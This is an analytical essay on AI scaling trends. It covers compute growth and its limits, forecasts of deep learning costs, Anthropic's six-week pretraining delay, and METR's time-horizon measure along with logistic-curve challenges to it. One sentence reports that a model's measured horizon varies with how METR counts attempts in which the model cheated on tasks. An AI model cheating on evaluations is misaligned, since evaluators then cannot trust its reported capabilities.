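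At fivefold growth a year, compute rises 500-fold in just under four years. The error would then halve about every four years, which is a slow exponential decline. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so each halving would cost around 130 times as much as the one before. Better methods would not obviously make halving the error faster or cheaper, because the ninth-power relationship comes from comparing models of different years and so already includes much of their benefit.

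The argument is sound but incomplete. Capability scores are compatible with it, since the best score on Epoch's index rose by a steady 14 points a year while compute grew exponentially. But the argument leaves out the value of a halved error rate or a 14-point gain, and investors will keep paying for diminishing returns as long as the returns exceed the cost.

### A forecast that deep learning would become unaffordable

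Thompson and his co-authors also used their curve to forecast, and enough time has passed to check the result. When they started, in 2020, the best systems misclassified about 11.5% of ImageNet photographs, as Synced (2020) reported. In a research brief that year, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), they calculated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more computing even on the more optimistic of two fitted curves. On current trends, they concluded, deep learning could not get there without a fundamental redesign. (The ninth power alone would give a factor of about 1,800, so the projection must rest on a steeper relation.)

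The 2025 date comes from the 2021 article, in which Thompson and colleagues wrote that extending the gains of recent years might suggest an error rate of 5% by that year. Training such a system would take 10^28 operations, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect this to happen. They gave the figure to show that the trend had to break, because researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on such problems and let progress languish. The forecast was conditional on the trend continuing, so it isn't refuted by the fact that no one spent $100 billion on an image classifier.

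In the 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the best error rate was 9.0%, and reaching 5% would take 567 times more compute, or about 10^26 operations and $1 billion. That cost was 100 times lower than the estimate from about a year earlier. The revision also gives a second projection, from a curve in which compute rises exponentially with performance instead of as a power of it. Both curves fitted the data about equally well, but the second puts the cost of a 5% error rate at $100 trillion. With an uncertainty that large, the forecast could support little more than the conclusion that reaching 5% would be very expensive.

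The doubts about error rates look justified. If the ImageNet error rate had fallen by the same percentage each year from 11.5% in 2020 to 5% in 2025, it would have been 8.2% in 2022. The best system that year reached 9.0%, so progress was already behind the trend.

Anyone who took the warning to mean that companies would soon stop spending was wrong. The 2021 article mentions that OpenAI found a mistake in GPT-3 but left it in, because retraining a model that had cost more than $4 million wasn't feasible. By 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Companies spent sums on language models that had seemed prohibitive for classifying photographs. Training Grok 4, for example, took about five times as much compute as the 2022 revision had calculated for a 5% error rate on that task.

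Methods did become more efficient. The 2022 revision estimates that three years of better algorithms for image classification were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2 times a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues later found for language. But developers used the savings to train more capable models, and total compute kept rising. The alternatives discussed in 2021 included analog and quantum hardware and a return to systems built on expert knowledge. Developers instead did something closer to an option that was considered but doubted at the time, which was to train one system on varied data and use it in many areas. The training cost of a general model can be spread over millions of users, while that of an ImageNet classifier could not. The forecast was roughly right about the cost curve but underestimated how much people would be willing to pay.

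### What could end the growth

Several limits could still slow the growth of training compute, and the supply of chips looks like the nearest. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, and don't get longer, a training cluster that uses 5% of the world's new chips would need all of them after a little over four years.

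The top laboratories can still increase their computing power faster than the world total grows, because most AI computing power is outside them. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to do so through 2026, but within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth depends on total production. The industry would then have to build even faster to keep up the pace, which would take dramatic economic changes because spending is already near $1 trillion a year. Cheaper chips help only somewhat. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, with jumps when new generations of chips arrive.

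Companies have also been training models for longer. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a shorter run that starts later can use newer chips and methods. Epoch expected runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. This now looks early, because if the largest runs take three to four months, as the outside estimates in the previous section suggest, they would reach nine months only around 2029 or 2030 at the same rate. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to perhaps three or three and a half times a year.

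Power supply and construction time also limit how fast training compute can grow. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds anything bigger by then, the largest site will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Sites this large draw around a gigawatt, as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build, so companies have already decided much of what will exist in 2028. Training runs could still grow without larger sites, however. Assuming roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days, and a three-and-a-half-month run on the whole site would be about eleven times as large as Grok 4's. Epoch AI thinks the present trends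 can continue through 2030.

There is less evidence on data. Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, cites an Epoch estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that now trains on a tenth of the stock would need all of it in about three years. This limit affects reinforcement learning less, because the model produces much of its own training material.

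None of these limits implies a sudden stop. If compute for the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales, it would still grow exponentially, doubling every nine months, which is about twice the present doubling time. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a larger effect on capabilities than the slowdown in compute alone would cause, because efficiency gains that depend on scale would slow too.

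### Anthropic's delay

Companies can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for going slowly enough to handle the risks, but not stopping. He revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His stated reasons were to better secure the model's weights (its learned parameters) and improve its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

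At the trend rate, training compute grows by about a quarter of a doubling in six weeks, but a six-week delay may have a much smaller effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI development and found that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. During the delay, Anthropic continues its other research and development, which is most of the work that leads to better models.

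These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. According to Lifland, using the 14-day version throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. By these estimates, a short wait before using a model delays automation more than a longer wait before training one.

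Even so, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

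## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

A model's training compute and loss don't show how much useful work it can do. METR designed the time horizon to express ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. On its chart, the length of the tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has grown from a few seconds of human work in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Fithian credits the chart with convincing many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially.

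### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a suite of 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trades on past data.

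Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.) METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

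AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. An attempt either passes or fails, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline for each model separately:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows a decreasing logistic curve. The curve describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, so it has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β).

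As an example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts | Approximate odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3¾ minutes | 94 | 16 to 1 |
| 15 minutes | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 1 to 4 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 1 to 16 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

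The last step is to compare models. Suppose another model comes out a year later with a 50% horizon of four hours. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes has risen from 5.9 to 7.9, which is two doublings in twelve months, or one every six months. With more than two models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date and calculates the doubling time from its slope. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the whole calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

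### Successive estimates

The original study, from March 2025, covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to those of early 2025. The revised version adds OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend. But o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

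In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested 14 of the models on it again. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times under the old and new suites. (Models from before 2023 kept their old results in both columns.)

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
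| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Only part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to about four is an acceleration, though people often describe all of it that way. Starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days. The remaining reduction, to 131 days, comes mostly from the new tasks. They lowered the original GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line steeper. The two columns also include slightly different sets of models. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

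The newest models soon exceeded what this suite could measure, too. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

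November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside January's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 (107 to 161 days) and longer than January's estimate of 89 days for the trend since 2024. It therefore supports the faster pace of recent years but isn't evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

### Failure rates and half-lives

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why horizons grow exponentially. It proposes that a model has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute of human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so a model's 50% horizon, h, would be its half-life, and its chance of finishing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so a model with a 50% chance of finishing one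 day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon, just as halving the error rate did in the earlier calculation with separate steps. So if developers halve the hazard rate every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, whether it is defined at 50% or 80% success.

Some direct evidence suggests that models have become better at avoiding fatal mistakes. METR's researchers read a sample of failed attempts and found that a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, and the tasks it failed were harder.

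The hazard-rate account is of limited use for forecasting. It attributes exponential growth in the horizon to an exponential fall in the failure rate, but doesn't explain why the failure rate would halve on a regular schedule. We have as much reason to doubt that the failure rate will keep halving as that the horizon will keep doubling.

A constant failure rate doesn't quite fit the data either. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across the models METR tested, the 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, so models fail more often than predicted on short tasks and succeed more often on long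 ones.

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that hazard rates decline as a task goes on, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. On this view, a model that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.)

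Suppose that a model's hazard rate is constant on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. Few additional attempts fail in the second hour because almost all the attempts on the difficult kind of task have already failed. Zhao proves that METR's curve could come entirely from such a mixture whenever β is 1 or less, meaning that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is below 1, the curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

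Tasks of the same length seem to differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Fithian's reanalysis, all of an AI's attempts at a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length mattered. A 50% chance of success therefore often means that the model can do half of the tasks of that length and can't do the others, so trying again won't help much.

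Repeated attempts at a task can also provide some evidence about whether the hazard rate changes during it. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes out of four would then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, but Zhao cites an estimate from METR's data that it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this would mean that the hazard rate rises during a task, contrary to Ord's later view.

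But this conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments, using artificial tasks in which every step could be checked. When the number of steps doubled, two reasoning models became less accurate even on the first steps, which hadn't changed. Longer tasks can therefore be harder from the start, and METR's data don't show whether hazard rates rise or fall during a task.

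The trend doesn't depend on how the hazard rate changes within a task. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as β stays the same, so both double at the same rate. Extrapolations to high reliability are much more sensitive to the hazard rate. If it is constant, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 52 seconds at 99%, but small changes in the shape of the curve would make that figure much higher or lower. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, and METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

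### How accurate the estimates are

METR's confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for the strongest models. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On the new suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. A factor of two is one doubling, or about four to seven months of progress, so a 20% difference between two models' horizons is too small to rank them reliably.

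The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon without changing the slope much. This is less true for recent models, which can complete most of the tasks, so their horizons depend on a few long tasks and on the exact shape of the fitted curve.

In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then investigated for METR how much other modeling choices affect the estimates, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model measured at the time.

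| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

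The second row is paradoxical because a model that made no mistakes on short tasks would be better than the real Opus 4.6 but would get a shorter 50% horizon. METR's formula assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

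Opus 4.6's time horizon falls when the public tasks are left out, almost entirely because that removes five machine learning tasks at which it did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, but even so, five tasks can add nearly five hours to the horizon.

The human times are perhaps the weakest part of the data. METR timed successful human attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Barry found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. The adjustment in the table is meant to correct for this, but it is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. All but the most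 extreme of these variations are within METR's wide confidence intervals.

Such errors affect estimates of how fast AI is improving only if they change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

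This is reassuring about the trend since 2019, in which horizons grew by a factor of thousands, but less so about the recent trend, because an error that affects only long tasks affects only recent models. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about six and a half doublings in 32 months. If METR had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, the horizon would have doubled only about five and a half times, and the average doubling time would be 5.8 months instead of 4.9. METR's Tom Cunningham has made the same point about the apparent speed-up in 2025. The error could also go the other way, because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

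The November update has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates too. Fithian adds that longer tasks might not become harder for AI at the same rate as the existing ones. If tasks in some range of lengths were unusually easy or hard for AI, the trend would speed up or slow down there even if the pace of AI development stayed the same.

Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI from its pattern of successes, allowing for the uneven relation between human time and difficulty. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show general ability at software tasks more accurately than it shows hours. Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential growth.

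### What METR says the horizon does not show

The hours in an eight-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task, not the time a model can work alone, as is often assumed. A model usually finishes several times faster. Doing many short jobs in a row does not lengthen a model's horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

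In January 2026, Kwa published for METR a list of the measure's limitations. A 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is only worth automating if the success rate is at least 98%. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI automates. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix.

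Horizons also vary between kinds of work. With the same method, METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. If horizons for such tasks double every four months, they are about two years behind those for software. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, so short horizons don't necessarily mean slow growth. The method hardly works for some collections of tasks. Expensive freelance programming jobs presumably take longer, but OpenAI found no correlation between the price of these jobs and its models' success at them, and Kwa doesn't know why.

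Even for the same programming task, the horizon depends on whose completion times METR uses. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. The models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A model with a five-hour horizon based on the contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of 17 minutes to an hour based on the maintainers' times. Horizons are also much shorter on real work at AI companies, where the users know their own code.

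Very long horizons are hard to define. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but a person who spends months on a project usually works with other people. Kwa writes that if a model had a three-year horizon, there would be no right answer to whether it could do a project of that length alone or would need the kind of feedback a manager gives an employee, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person. He accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, since an AI as capable as people at everything would have an infinite horizon. But in one forecasting model, the assumption about how quickly doubling times shrink can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

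Kwa still defends the main result. He argues that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times should have little effect on the long-run slope. He considers that slope, one doubling every six or seven months, one of the study's most important numbers, and much more important than the horizon of any particular model. His argument is strong for the seven-month trend but weaker for the faster trend since 2023, which relies more on long tasks that METR never timed.

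### Tasks that need judgment

METR's original tasks favour the models because software can score them and developers have used reinforcement learning extensively on similar tasks. To make a task that software can score but that doesn't exaggerate a model's practical ability, METR would have to design more realistic training material than the AI companies do, which Kwa says is hard.

The 2025 study looked for signs of this problem by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. In follow-up work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the overall quality of the models' work instead of using an automatic score.

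The November 2026 update also included work that has no automatic score. In one test, models proposed designs for new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the proposals useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America.

METR's grades for the models' evaluation designs rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. The newer designs were still of no use to the people grading them. Presumably the bar measures competence, and a busy research team wouldn't carry out every competent proposal.

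A lack of quick, clear feedback plausibly explains the weakness, though these tests can't prove it. In programming, a model can test its code within seconds, and a developer can reward it for millions of successes. Someone who chooses a research direction may not learn for months whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. Developers therefore have much less to train a model on, and the model gets no error message when it makes a poor choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

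The tests produced only two verbal grades, a year apart, which isn't enough to show how fast models are improving at such work. If their judgment improves as fast as their programming but from a lower level, as in the earlier comparison of messy and clean tasks, it will reach any given standard some years later. If it improves more slowly, the gap will keep growing, and the 3.6-month doubling will apply to a shrinking share of the remaining work. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

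## The same data fitted with an S-shaped curve

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, so its doubling times assume that growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the same measurements. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so if the fit was right, horizons were already rising more slowly when the paper came out eight months later. Newer models have since far exceeded the curve's ceiling. The paper's more modest claim, that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, has held up better.

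### The logistic fit

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, speed and inflection date that minimized the squared errors. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These figures only make sense in squared minutes, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

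Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. They judged each curve on the same 15 points they had fitted it to, which favours the logistic because it has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. They also call the comparison of errors unfair, because METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they measured its errors in the horizon itself.

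They later turned the paper into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The original title contained a question and the phrase "a competing hypothesis", while the title of *Position* states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The new abstract keeps the disclaimer about forecasting and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### The implied ceiling

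A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this curve's ceiling is twice its value on 6 June 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives METR's estimated horizons for two models from around that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. The curve was therefore at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, and its ceiling was about 3 hours 20 minutes.

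METR had already published a result above that ceiling when the paper appeared. On 19 December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval for that horizon started below 2 hours, so this result alone did not refute the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it corrected down to about 12 hours in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

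METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new, larger suite than on the old one, so a fair ceiling for newer models is about 5 hours 10 minutes. The low end of Opus 4.6's interval is only slightly above that. But in an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) found that some horizons stayed above 8 hours even when he counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long, to guard against overestimated task lengths.

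The table compares the logistic curve with two exponentials. The logistic is a reconstruction, with its speed set so that it passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025. Both exponentials start from GPT-5 in August 2025. One doubles every 207 days, as in METR's original study, and the other every 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2023. All three are adjusted to the larger suite.

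| Date | Logistic curve | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 131 days | METR's estimate for the leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 4.6 hours | 6.5 hours | 9 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 5.1 hours | 17 hours | 43 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

By November the logistic curve was too low by a factor of about eight, and the slower exponential by a factor of more than two. The faster exponential came very close, though partly by luck, since the human times for METR's newest tasks are mostly estimates. Estimates for other models also suggest that the logistic curve was too low. R&D World reports figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated, and even the lowest is twice the logistic curve's ceiling.

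### Minutes or logarithms

The logistic curve did so well on the original data mainly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by 14 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so a curve that predicts double that is off by 5 minutes and adds 25. If errors are measured on a logarithmic scale instead, only the ratio of the predicted horizon to the actual one matters, and the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

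A curve fitted to horizons measured in minutes can therefore be wrong by a huge factor for early models while adding almost nothing to the fitting error. The reconstructed logistic gives GPT-4 a horizon of 11 seconds and GPT-2 a horizon of about 30 millionths of a second, when METR's estimate for GPT-2 was 2 seconds. The GPT-2 figure is too low by a factor of more than 50,000, or about 16 doublings, but the difference in minutes is tiny. The curve fits the models from late 2024 onwards quite well, and the models from the five years before that have almost no influence on it.

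This probably explains why METR and Ge and colleagues disagreed about the inflection point. METR had also considered a logistic curve in its original study, and put the inflection point far in the future. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve keeps getting flatter, and by the inflection point its slope has fallen to half the original. METR's horizons had been getting steeper on that scale since 2024, so the slowdown in a logistic curve fitted to the logarithms has to come later.

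The right way to measure errors depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many hours of work the next model can do may care most about errors in hours. But the dispute is about whether growth by a constant factor has continued since 2019, and a curve that is wrong by a factor of thousands for the early models is poor evidence on that.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that explains why growth might look exponential for a while and then stop. It treats a model's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

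horizon = base × (1 + boost)

The boost is zero for models that developers haven't trained to reason. If a model's base ability is worth 20 minutes and its boost is 4, its horizon is 100 minutes. Base ability and the boost follow separate logistic curves over time.

On this account, larger models and more data raised base ability exponentially until further scaling became too expensive. OpenAI then released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and rapid improvement in reasoning kept total ability growing. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The second date is an extrapolation, more than six months past the newest model in the data.

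The model's account of past progress is plausible. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3 while capability scores rose a lot, as one would expect if reasoning had replaced base ability as the main source of gains. But the loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, so base ability seems to have started growing again, even though its growth is almost over in the model.

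The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 11 hours by that date, after adjusting for the larger suite. Reasoning would then have been at about half its ceiling, so the horizon could roughly double once more, to a little over 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about twice that. The forecast was too low, but within METR's usual margin of error, so it did much better than the simple logistic curve.

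The paper's comparison of errors gives little support to this model. The model's mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's simple exponential and 2,875 for a version in which base ability and reasoning both grow exponentially. The gap between 204 and 2,875 is weak evidence for logistic growth. The exponential version becomes METR's curve if the boost is close to zero, so its best fit in minutes could not have been eight times worse than METR's. Its error is probably so high because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks and then measured the error in minutes.

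They also proved a theorem about multiplying logistic curves. Suppose that several technologies improve along logistic curves of the same speed, with evenly spaced inflection points, and that total capability is the product of these curves. The total then grows roughly exponentially until the last technology levels off, even though the others level off earlier.

But the growth isn't quite steady, because fewer technologies contribute over time. If a product of three such curves doubles every 4 months at first, it doubles every 6 months once one curve has levelled off and every 12 months once two have. In METR's data, growth has instead sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The formula with base ability and a boost can produce such a speed-up, because reasoning adds nothing before it arrives and can then improve faster than base ability did.

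Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will end unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is. The theorem doesn't provide an estimate, because it takes the number of technologies as given.

### Why early data can't settle the question

Even a perfect fitting method would have struggled with the data available in February 2026, because a logistic curve is nearly exponential at first. If the ceiling is L, then n doubling times before the inflection point, the matching exponential is at L/2ⁿ and the logistic is at L/(2ⁿ + 1). The table uses a ceiling of 200 minutes.

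| Position | Matching exponential | Logistic curve | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings before the inflection point | 25 minutes | 22 minutes | 11% |
| 2 doublings before | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 20% |
| 1 doubling before | 100 minutes | 67 minutes | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 200 minutes | 100 minutes | 50% |
| 1 doubling after | 400 minutes | 133 minutes | 67% |
| 2 doublings after | 800 minutes | 160 minutes | 80% |

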